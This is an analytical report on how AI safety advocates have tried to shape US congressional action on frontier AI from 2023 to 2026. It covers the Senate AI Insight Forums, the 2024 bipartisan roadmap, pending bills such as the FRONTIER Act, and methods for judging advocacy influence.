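# AI safety advocates and the agenda of the US Congress, 2023–2026: influence without a frontier AI law

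## What Congress has done on frontier AI, and how to judge influence when no law passes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and bills often define them by the computing power used to train them. Since 2023, a loose collection of researchers, non-profits and campaigners has pressed the US Congress to regulate the companies that build these models. These safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over an AI system. They have spoken at Senate forums, testified at hearings, helped shape legislation and lobbied for it.

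By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no law governing the developers of frontier models. It had held many hearings on frontier AI, and its members had published frameworks (outlines of legislation with no legal force) and introduced many bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of bills in the dozens, some of them meant to help the industry grow.

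Three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, describes them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper has already told the party's leaders that the Senate is "acting too slowly". In a November letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" that would include support for third-party evaluation.

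The advocates won no frontier AI law in three years, but passing laws is a poor measure of influence. A group can lose its bill and still change what a government or a company does, and a law that a group celebrates might have passed without it.

### The path of a bill, and the shortcut

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so advocates first need a sponsor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the bill then normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks the ones that get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly, answer questions and submit a longer written statement, but a bill can advance without a hearing. The more important step is the markup, where committee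 members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to approve the text, so one markup is better evidence of support than several hearings.

House leaders bring up most bills under a procedure that limits debate to forty minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For most other bills, the Rules Committee writes special terms and a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill usually takes three-fifths of senators. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, either by trading amendments or through a conference committee of members from each. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill still pending when it ends lapses and must be reintroduced.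 The present Congress ends in early January 2027.

Frontier AI bills have stalled well short of becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) reported that no bill had a critical mass of support. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar on a successor to a bill that had cleared committee in the previous Congress but gone no further. Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz wanted a markup but was unsure of bipartisan agreement, and Majority Whip John Barrasso saw nothing close to a vote.

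Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill look for another bill to attach it to, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A senator willing to block a technology bill on its own may not be willing to block the defence bill to stop it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research, became law this way in January 2021. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, may be next. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott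 as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

An AI provision attached to a defence bill can pass or fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The House passed its defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran. The terms of debate also tied it to an unrelated bill on voter identification, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Attaching provisions in this way also complicates the record. A handful of leaders decide which provisions to include, often with little public debate, and when a provision becomes law as part of another bill, its original bill is still recorded as a failure.

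### Four groups that ask for similar text

Safety advocates are rarely the only group that wants a given provision. AI companies also lobby for federal rules, sometimes because they share the advocates' concerns and often because one national standard is easier to comply with than fifty state ones. Civil rights and consumer groups care about discrimination, privacy, fraud and harm to children, and they tend to favour independent testing and strong state laws. China hawks, the legislators and policy groups whose main concern is strategic rivalry with China, want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

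The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, shows how one bill can appeal to several of them at once. It would have required large developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, and it would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. A company could accept the framework requirement to get preemption, and a safety advocate could accept preemption to get the frameworks, though Roll Call reported that the preemption clause put some advocates off altogether.

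Safety advocates and China hawks can form a different alliance around export controls on chips. The hawks want to protect an American lead. The advocates want a practical point of control, which chips provide because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced ones. But rivalry with China works against the advocates on domestic rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development in September, saying the country would "lose our edge to China".

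So a match between what safety advocates asked for and what a bill contains proves little by itself. The groups also differ in strength. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of research on how governments choose their priorities, cites work by Khanal and colleagues that calls the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies can draw attention to a problem, offer their own products as the remedy and pay for the lobbying that follows. When such a company and a small non-profit ask for the same sentence in a bill, a reasonable first guess is that the company had more influence.

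### What a failed bill can still change

Counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advocates' work. It can be zero for a famous victory, and there are at least five ways it can be positive for a defeat.

The plainest way an unpassed bill can have influence is for someone to reuse its text. After a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Because the bill already existed, he did not have to draft a new one.

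Another sign of possible influence is that a president, an agency or a state legislature does what Congress would not. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Senator Josh Hawley, whose own bill with Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, said in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally. The bills may not deserve the credit, because influence can also run the other way. Hashim and colleagues remark that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

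Advocates may also block provisions they consider harmful. The original FRONTIER Act would have set aside state laws for three years, whereas none of the three December proposals preempts stronger state laws. If opposition from safety advocates helped remove that clause, counting enacted laws would miss part of their achievement. They were not the only opponents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also objects to preemption where the federal standard is too weak.

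Companies may change their conduct before a law requires it. A developer that expects mandatory testing has reason to start early, to be ready or to persuade legislators that no mandate is necessary. The possibility that companies are trying to avoid a mandate makes early testing an ambiguous gain for safety advocates. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said of the companies in September. Each voluntary measure makes that position easier to defend, and so could prevent the law that advocates want.

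Finally, advocates may influence Congress by having a bill ready, since one that fails to advance in a quiet year may be the only workable text available when a crisis arrives.

### Policy windows

The case for readiness rests largely on the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists work out remedies, often long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, interest-group pressure and shifts in public mood. Occasionally the streams meet and open a policy window, when a proposal can get onto the agenda. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their time and resources in an idea, try to join the streams while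 the window is open.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may have to prepare solutions in advance, because policymakers often turn abruptly to another problem before they can consider options from scratch. They add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. When alarm about AI surged in September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal could press congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had already written, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But political conditions were still unfavorable, with President Trump calling the danger a "hoax" and the midterm elections weeks away.

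Later scholars have found this combination common enough to build it into the theory. In a model by Herweg and colleagues, which Signé summarises, a proposal has to get through two windows. In the agenda window, a problem and a remedy come together to form a proposal. In the decision window, party numbers, veto powers and bargaining determine whether it is adopted. Safety advocates might have had considerable influence in the first window without getting anything adopted in the second. Thomas Birkland found that a shocking event does not open a window by itself, and that its effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over it. A 2024 study by Schiff is less encouraging for the advocates. It found that public attention to AI on social media drew Congress's attention when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics.

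*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges the complaint that researchers apply Kingdon's scheme loosely. A review of more than 300 articles found that they used the same terms but defined them differently. In hindsight, a researcher can attribute almost any failure to a closed window and any success to an open one. A claim that a failed bill was useful preparation therefore needs, at a minimum, evidence that a legislator picked up the text and a reason to think that a worse text, or none, would otherwise have taken its place.

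### Why credit is hard to assign, and four tests

In a 2011 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained the wider difficulty of judging influence by comparing two American campaigns. The campaign for health care reform had decades of work behind it, a developed plan and tens of millions of dollars for grassroots organising, and it ended in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The campaign for cap and trade, a market in permits to emit carbon, had a former vice president, a united front of well-funded environmental groups and substantial business support, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference "may have been mainly a function of dumb luck". They observe that no legislative success belongs to one organisation, that one group's work often benefits another, and that every advocate has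 an incentive to exaggerate.

In an interview with the consultancy Firetail, published as *A shield not a sword*, Teles later compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which someone spins the cylinder every day. Chance mostly decides when the gun goes off, but it can't go off if the advocate never loaded a bullet. Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge whole organisations over long periods, relying more on informed judgement than on metrics.

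That is sensible advice, and also rather comfortable for the people it covers. If luck explains the defeats and patience excuses the quiet years, a group that achieves nothing can go on indefinitely. It helps to have questions that can come back with the answer no. Four of them apply to each of the cases that follow:

1. *Did the advocates ask first?* Dates on reports, testimony and model bills usually settle this. A yes rules out the possibility that the advocates merely endorsed what legislators had already proposed. It does not show that anyone listened.
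2. *Does the text match their request?* A shared wish for "independent testing" is weak evidence, since several groups hold it. An odd detail is stronger. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put testing in the Energy Department, while the three December proposals look to the Commerce Department, so an advocate who had argued early for Energy would have something to point to.
3. *Did someone with more power want it anyway?* If a committee chair, a large company or the White House was already set on the provision, the advocates can claim at most some of its wording or timing.
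4. *Do insiders credit them?* Teles and Schmitt think that people inside a policy network usually know who counts, but that they confide in few outsiders. Thanks in public cost nothing, and sponsors like to keep the credit. The headline *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Indiana station WBIW, names one senator and no outside group.

The question about more powerful supporters matters most because it comes closest to addressing what would have happened without the advocates. The other three questions mainly help determine whether a claim of influence is plausible enough to pursue.

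### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provision requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents does 10 units of good in each year it is in force. Without the advocates, it has a 35% chance of passing. If it passes, it takes effect at the start of 2028 and lasts ten years, until a newer law replaces it at the end of 2037. Advocates might raise the chance of passage to 40%, or they might leave it at 35% and bring the start forward by a year.

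| Case | Chance of passage | Years in force if passed | Expected benefit | Gain from advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy | 35% | 10 | 35 | none |
| Higher chance | 40% | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Earlier start | 35% | 11 | 38.5 | 3.5 |

The gains differ because the value of a higher chance of passage grows with how long the provision would last, while an earlier start adds one year however long that is. If the provision would last twenty years, the gain from the higher chance doubles to 10 and the gain from the earlier start stays at 3.5. The two are equal at seven years. If the provision was certain to pass anyway, nobody can raise its chance, and starting a year earlier is worth the full 10.

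The result depends heavily on the assumption that all years are worth the same. If 2027 were an unusually dangerous year and the provision did 30 units of good in it, the earlier start would be worth 10.5 units. This reasoning underlies Hashim and colleagues' main complaint about the SAFE AI Act, that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

Suppose the provision passes after the advocates have raised its chance from 35% to 40%. If their work never did any harm, there is a one in eight chance (5 of the 40 percentage points) that the provision would have failed without them, so they cannot take credit for all 100 units, though they will be inclined to. If the provision fails, which was always the likelier result, their work was still worth 5 units in expectation when they did it.

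Adding up the credit due to each group can also count the same influence twice or miss it entirely. Suppose a safety group and a group of China hawks together raised the odds from 35% to 40%, and neither could have moved them alone. Each can truthfully claim that the whole rise depended on it, so a funder who adds the two claims counts ten points instead of five. If instead either group alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, and the same method gives both zero credit even though the odds rose.

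The Shapley value, a standard way to divide such a total in game theory, averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants might have joined. Here it gives each group two and a half points in both versions of the story. It suits an overall tally of what a movement achieved, but a single group deciding whether to join a campaign should consider how much its own joining would add, which may be all five points or none, depending on who has already joined.

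## The Senate AI Insight Forums of 2023 and the roadmap of May 2024

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, said that committee hearings alone would be too slow for writing AI rules. He proposed a set of principles, the SAFE Innovation Framework, and a series of forums that he hoped would turn them into bills. Over the next eleven months the effort produced nine closed forums and a 31-page policy roadmap. Safety advocates spoke at two of the forums, and the roadmap included several of their requests, most in a much weaker form.

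SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, security covered hostile states and criminals as well as lost jobs. Accountability covered biased hiring, the tracking of children and the unpaid use of artists' work. Foundations meant elections and democratic norms, and explainability meant a user's ability to find out why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in half a sentence. He put innovation ahead of all four as the "north star". He promised to work hard towards "comprehensive legislation", warned that success was not guaranteed, and said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of the response.

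Even so, one of the ten subjects Schumer listed for the forums was "guarding against doomsday scenarios". This may be the clearest mark that safety advocates left on the process, though none of them had yet spoken at a forum. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Schumer had also talked for months with more than 100 executives, scientists and advocates, and he did not say who had suggested the subject. But when he opened the session on it, the first thing he mentioned to show why it mattered to the public was the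 open letter (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

### Who had a seat

The forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. Schumer hosted them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. Reporters could not attend, so Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reconstructed the conversations from written statements and interviews with attendees. More than 65 senators went to the first session but could only listen to the guests, who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Elizabeth Warren, who was present, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, all the guests raised their hands, but they disagreed about which bodies should do it. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely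 on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

An appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the roadmap that came out of the forums, lists the guests at each one. There were 174 seats and 169 people, because five people came twice. The table sorts the seats by the affiliation printed beside each name, under these rules:

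- Companies include investors, law and consulting firms, and trade associations.
- Civil society takes in unions, non-profits, think tanks and professional bodies, including policy centres inside universities.
- Academics hold a university post or work in a university laboratory.
- Safety advocates are people from outside the AI companies who, by the time of their forum, had made catastrophic risk from advanced AI their main public cause. They appear only in that column.
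- The remaining five are two state officials, a former senator, a former director of a weapons laboratory and a retired colonel.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Seats | Companies | Civil society | Academics | Safety advocates | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural | 13 Sept | 31 | 19 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 24 Oct | 21 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Workforce | 1 Nov | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
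| High-impact uses | 1 Nov | 16 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elections and democracy | 8 Nov | 18 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy and liability | 8 Nov | 16 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency and copyright | 29 Nov | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term risk | 6 Dec | 17 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| National security | 6 Dec | 21 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **174** | **77** | **70** | **18** | **4** | **5** |

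Companies had 44% of the seats at the forums, and safety advocates had a little over 2%. Unions had 16 of the civil society seats, four times as many as the advocates.

A looser definition of an advocate would raise their count slightly. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology campaign against the harms of technology in general, including those of advanced AI, and Mackenzie Arnold spoke on liability for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with an interest in extreme risks. Including all three would give the advocates seven of the 174 seats. Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, co-founders of Anthropic, share many of the advocates' worries but attended for an AI company, so they count as company representatives. Miller counted 22 people at the first forum, while the roadmap lists 31, including second guests from Meta, Palantir and Tesla.

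Forum guests did not always get much time to speak. At the forum on high-impact uses, several people told Miller that the head of the facial recognition firm Clearview AI got a notable share of the conversation, while Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, ran out of time to speak again. The session on long-term risk lasted two hours and had seventeen guests, an average of about seven minutes each without counting any time the senators spoke. Apart from the four hosts, Miller recorded only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, attending any part of it.

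### Tegmark at the forum on innovation

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, was the only safety advocate at any of the first seven forums. He was invited to the one on innovation, where he argued that strict early rules would help AI flourish. His example, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than thirty years. Tegmark argued that looser oversight had made the accident possible and that the industry lost decades of growth as a result.

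He made five requests. Developers of highly capable systems should have to pass independent audits and obtain a licence before release, and the burden of proof should fall on them. Anyone buying or renting large amounts of computing power, or starting a large training run, should have to register it. A central federal authority should oversee general-purpose AI. Developers should be liable for harm, and Congress should pay for more safety research. He wanted the government to refuse a licence for any system that nobody could control.

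The discussion that day was mostly about money and talent. In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), Tegmark complained of "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks". He said he had been the only guest to really raise the subject, and that another had told the group outright not to talk about it.

Schumer came out halfway through to tell reporters that participants had agreed on at least $32 billion of federal money for AI. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body formerly chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was in the room. By then he and Schmidt ran a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and between them they filled four seats across the nine forums, as many as all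 the safety advocates combined. Their access probably mattered less than what they asked for. Universities, chip makers and unions could all support more research money, and nobody at the table had to give anything up for it.

### An hour on risks and an hour on solutions

The session on long-term risk took place on the morning of 6 December. Schumer set aside the first hour for the dangers and the second for remedies, and asked his guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities they assigned to a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

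Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered because every plausible one was "unacceptably high". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That interest may have influenced their answers, but people who think the danger is imaginary are also more likely to go into the business.

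Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave no number either, but put the risk in the same range as other unproven disasters, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Andrew Ng, an investor and AI researcher, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

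Before the meeting, Axios had heard two common complaints about the subject: that it distracted from nearer harms, and that large companies used it to frighten Congress into passing rules their smaller rivals could not meet. The second complaint got little support in the room, according to Miller's sources, but the first got more. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could themselves grow into large-scale dangers, and several guests thought that work on present harms would build the institutions needed for later ones.

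In writing, the three safety advocates went much further than the conversation did. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told senators that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone had learned to control it. He wanted an international agreement not to build such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. As first steps for Congress he suggested:

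- an office with the power to license frontier development;
- in the meantime, mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with results going to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could halt a system in a national security emergency;
- a registry of advanced chips, recording where they are, who owns them and what for;
- more money for the Commerce Department to catch chip smugglers.

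Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argued that developers should have to prove that potentially dangerous models are safe. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared such a model to a new drug, which counts as unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. He said the proof should come before full training as well as before release, and a regulator should hold an off-switch. He opposed leaving the government to find the problems, because companies would then have much less reason to invest in safety research. He suggested initially choosing which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, and adjusting the threshold as methods improved.

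*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) accepted that "safe" was too vague a legal standard and proposed a few red lines that any regulator could recognise. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers, gave away classified information or defamed real people should be taken off the market immediately. Developers who release their models openly would have to build in registration and a way to shut down every copy remotely. This would have made most open release impractical, which was arguably the purpose.

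At the end of the morning, Schumer called research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, "key to decreasing existential risk" (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He said the government had a role in making sure this research happened quickly, and he called for enforceable guardrails against long-term risks as well as bias and misinformation. But he also said that competition among open-source developers could strengthen safety controls, whereas Bengio and Russell had both warned against the open release of the most powerful models. Young's view was milder. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* quoted him as saying that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that senators needed a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

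### What the senators wrote

The four hosts, two Republicans and two Democrats, published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. They described its contents as areas of consensus that deserved bipartisan consideration. This standard limited what safety advocates could hope for, because the hosts had to agree on every line and guests at the forums had split over licensing and over whether extreme risks were real.

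In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group called for federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to reach $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency funding to close the gap. It endorsed several bills by number, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power, and parts of the Future of AI Innovation Act, but it named no bill on frontier risk. It asked companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, and it asked committees to consider, explore or investigate most of the remaining issues.

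| Subject | What safety advocates requested | What the senators put in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Bourgon: mandatory tests, with results going to the AI Safety Institute. Tegmark: independent audits and a licence | Committees should work out which circumstances would justify a requirement |
| Which models to cover | Bengio: those above a threshold of training compute, adjusted over time | Those with certain capabilities, with stand-in measures only where tests fall short |
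| Advanced general AI | Bengio: no full training without evidence of safety. Russell: no release without it | Committees should define AGI, estimate its likelihood and risks, and then write a policy |
| Chips | Bourgon: a registry, more enforcement money, and a study of keeping chips in supervised data centres | More money and staff for export controls, and a look at security features built into chips |
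| Regulator | Tegmark: a central authority. Bourgon: a licensing office | No new regulator |
| Safety research | All four: more of it, with public funding | Legislation for research on AI risks, and money for the AI Safety Institute |

The senators' choice of capabilities over compute reflected a real disagreement and was not simply a dilution. Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, which is why Bengio wanted to start there, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), a review on the legal site Lawfare, quoted Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, who welcomed the senators' approach because it would leave most work on AI and biology alone. The weakness of the approach is that it depends on someone testing the models, which the senators did not propose to require.

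The roadmap reflects little of Schumer's interest in alignment. Its recommendations do not mention alignment research by name, and they discuss AGI in the chapter on national security rather than the one on safeguarding against AI risks.

The national security chapter also contains the most far-reaching passage on frontier models. The senators asked committees to decide "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. They also wanted a rule for when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data. None of the four advocates had asked for classification in their written statements. The idea probably came more from people worried about China than from people worried about losing control of AI.

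### Three phrases and the advocates' claim to them

Three passages of the roadmap can help show how much of it would be missing if safety advocates had not taken part. For each passage, the questions are who asked for it first, whether its wording matches what the advocates proposed, who else wanted it, and whether insiders credit the advocates.

The safety advocates' best claim to influence on the roadmap is its paragraph on AGI. In it the senators recognised "significant" uncertainty about AGI and asked committees to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks". The advocates had raised the subject early, when by Tegmark's account hardly anyone else at the forum on innovation would discuss it. No company or union is on record as wanting such a paragraph, and several company guests put the risk at zero. The wording, however, is not the advocates'.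 They wanted Congress to act despite the uncertainty, and Bengio had argued that drastic possible consequences were reason enough to do so. A request to measure the risk first sounds much more like Young's remark about gradations, or like the forum's official summary, which records agreement that risk assessment needs standard baselines.

Schumer's mention of the pause letter is evidence that the advocates deserve some credit, but for their campaign of spring 2023 rather than for anything said at a forum. Without that campaign, the senators would probably have held no session on doomsday and written nothing about AGI's dangers. The advocates cannot claim as much credit for the instruction the senators gave.

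The advocates have a weaker claim to the passage on evaluation before release, although it comes closer to something they wanted enacted. Tegmark and Bourgon both asked for mandatory testing, but guests at the forum on high-impact uses also wanted systems tested before deployment, for harm to civil rights, and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted tests both before and after. Fifteen companies had already promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems, among other voluntary measures. The advocates' distinctive additions were the licence and the burden of proof, and the senators adopted neither. Because the idea of pre-deployment evaluation was widely shared by the end of 2023, a sentence of this kind would probably have appeared without the advocates.

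The chip provisions match the advocates' requests most closely. Bourgon asked Congress to increase the Commerce Department's budget for enforcing export controls, and the senators called for new data systems and enough staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's enforcement arm. The senators' interest in security features on the chips themselves might also have come from the advocates, since Russell's statement mentions a hardware-based proposal from his earlier testimony. But powerful people wanted stronger controls for their own reasons. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times when he opened the forum on national security, which Miller found the least balanced of the nine because defence and technology companies dominated it. The advocates may have added support, but nothing suggests that it was decisive.

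Insiders' silence is weak evidence here. The senators thanked all 169 guests collectively, and the roadmap attributes no recommendation to any of them.

### The reception

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, a guest at the first forum, praised the roadmap as a guide to a more consistent regulatory approach. Civil society reactions, however, were "almost uniformly negative", according to a Tech Policy Press survey cited by Frazier. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Knowledge objected that the senators had put innovation ahead of safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended the forum on innovation, expressed "disappointment and sadness".

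These critics and the safety advocates had different objections. The civil liberties groups wanted more on discrimination, competition and oversight of present uses, and a stronger paragraph on AGI would not have satisfied them. The common complaint was that the roadmap was vague. Frazier called it a crucial step but reported a widespread feeling that it was "woefully light on details" given how long it had taken. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted its "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

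The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, praised the senators for not endorsing research pauses, expansive new regulatory schemes or complex licensing systems. This praise shows the advocates' defeat more clearly than most of the criticism did, because Tegmark's institute and MIRI had proposed these measures and their opponents saw the omission as a choice.

In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute published a long reply, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, which was polite about the senators' grasp of the subject. The senators had formed their group because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, but they then sent nearly every hard question back to the committees. The institute feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late, especially with an election due in November.

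Its policy staff tried to speed things up by proposing details the senators had left open. The senators had asked for proxies for capability, and the staff proposed several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under independent audit and licensing: 10^25 operations of training compute, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), two trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or a set score on a benchmark. A developer who trained a strong model with less compute would escape the first threshold but might still meet another. The staff also suggested that a new regulator could start inside either the Energy Department or the Commerce Department. Because they named both, they could claim little credit if either was later chosen.

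Although the roadmap was weak, advocates were sensible to quote it to the senators who wrote it. They could now show committee offices a bipartisan text that treated long-term risk as a proper subject for legislation. But the same text gave reluctant committee chairs a respectable reason to wait, since the senators had told committees to define, study and measure before regulating.

Frazier reports that Schumer answered the critics by saying the roadmap had never been meant to produce legislation by itself. It was meant to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass "before the end of the year". Young called it the most comprehensive set of bipartisan recommendations on AI that Congress had ever issued, which was probably true, though the standard was low. Schumer's defence fits what he said in June 2023 about committees staying in charge, but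 it fits less well with the rest of that speech, in which he promised a new process because the old one could not keep up and spoke of doing years of work in months. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein 2024) notes that the final document did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law.

### What the committees did with it in 2024

Senate committees approved several AI bills in 2024. The Rules Committee passed three on AI in elections, which Schumer had named in November 2023 as one of his highest priorities for legislation, on the day the roadmap came out. In July the Commerce Committee approved a larger batch, including the CREATE AI Act; the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law; and the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which dealt with risky uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. The July approvals were the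 closest any Senate committee came to acting on the roadmap's requests about risk. The roadmap had cited the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act by number, so both bills predated it, and it can at most have helped them advance.

The recommendations that mattered most to safety advocates fared worse. No Senate committee sent the full chamber a bill specifying when developers must have frontier models evaluated before release, setting a policy on AGI, or determining when a model should be classified. Export controls on AI models made some progress in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act a week after the roadmap appeared. The bill would have let the Commerce Department control such exports, but it never became law.

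The Democrats lost their Senate majority in the November 2024 elections, and with it Schumer's control of the floor. All of these bills lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

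## The House AI task force report of 2024 and the FRONTIER Act of 2026

The House ran its own inquiry into AI while the Senate working group was preparing and defending its roadmap. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force of 24 members, half from each party. Its chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and its co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Nineteen months after the task force reported, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. There is little evidence that the report led to the bill, and most of the bill's main provisions have closer precedents elsewhere.

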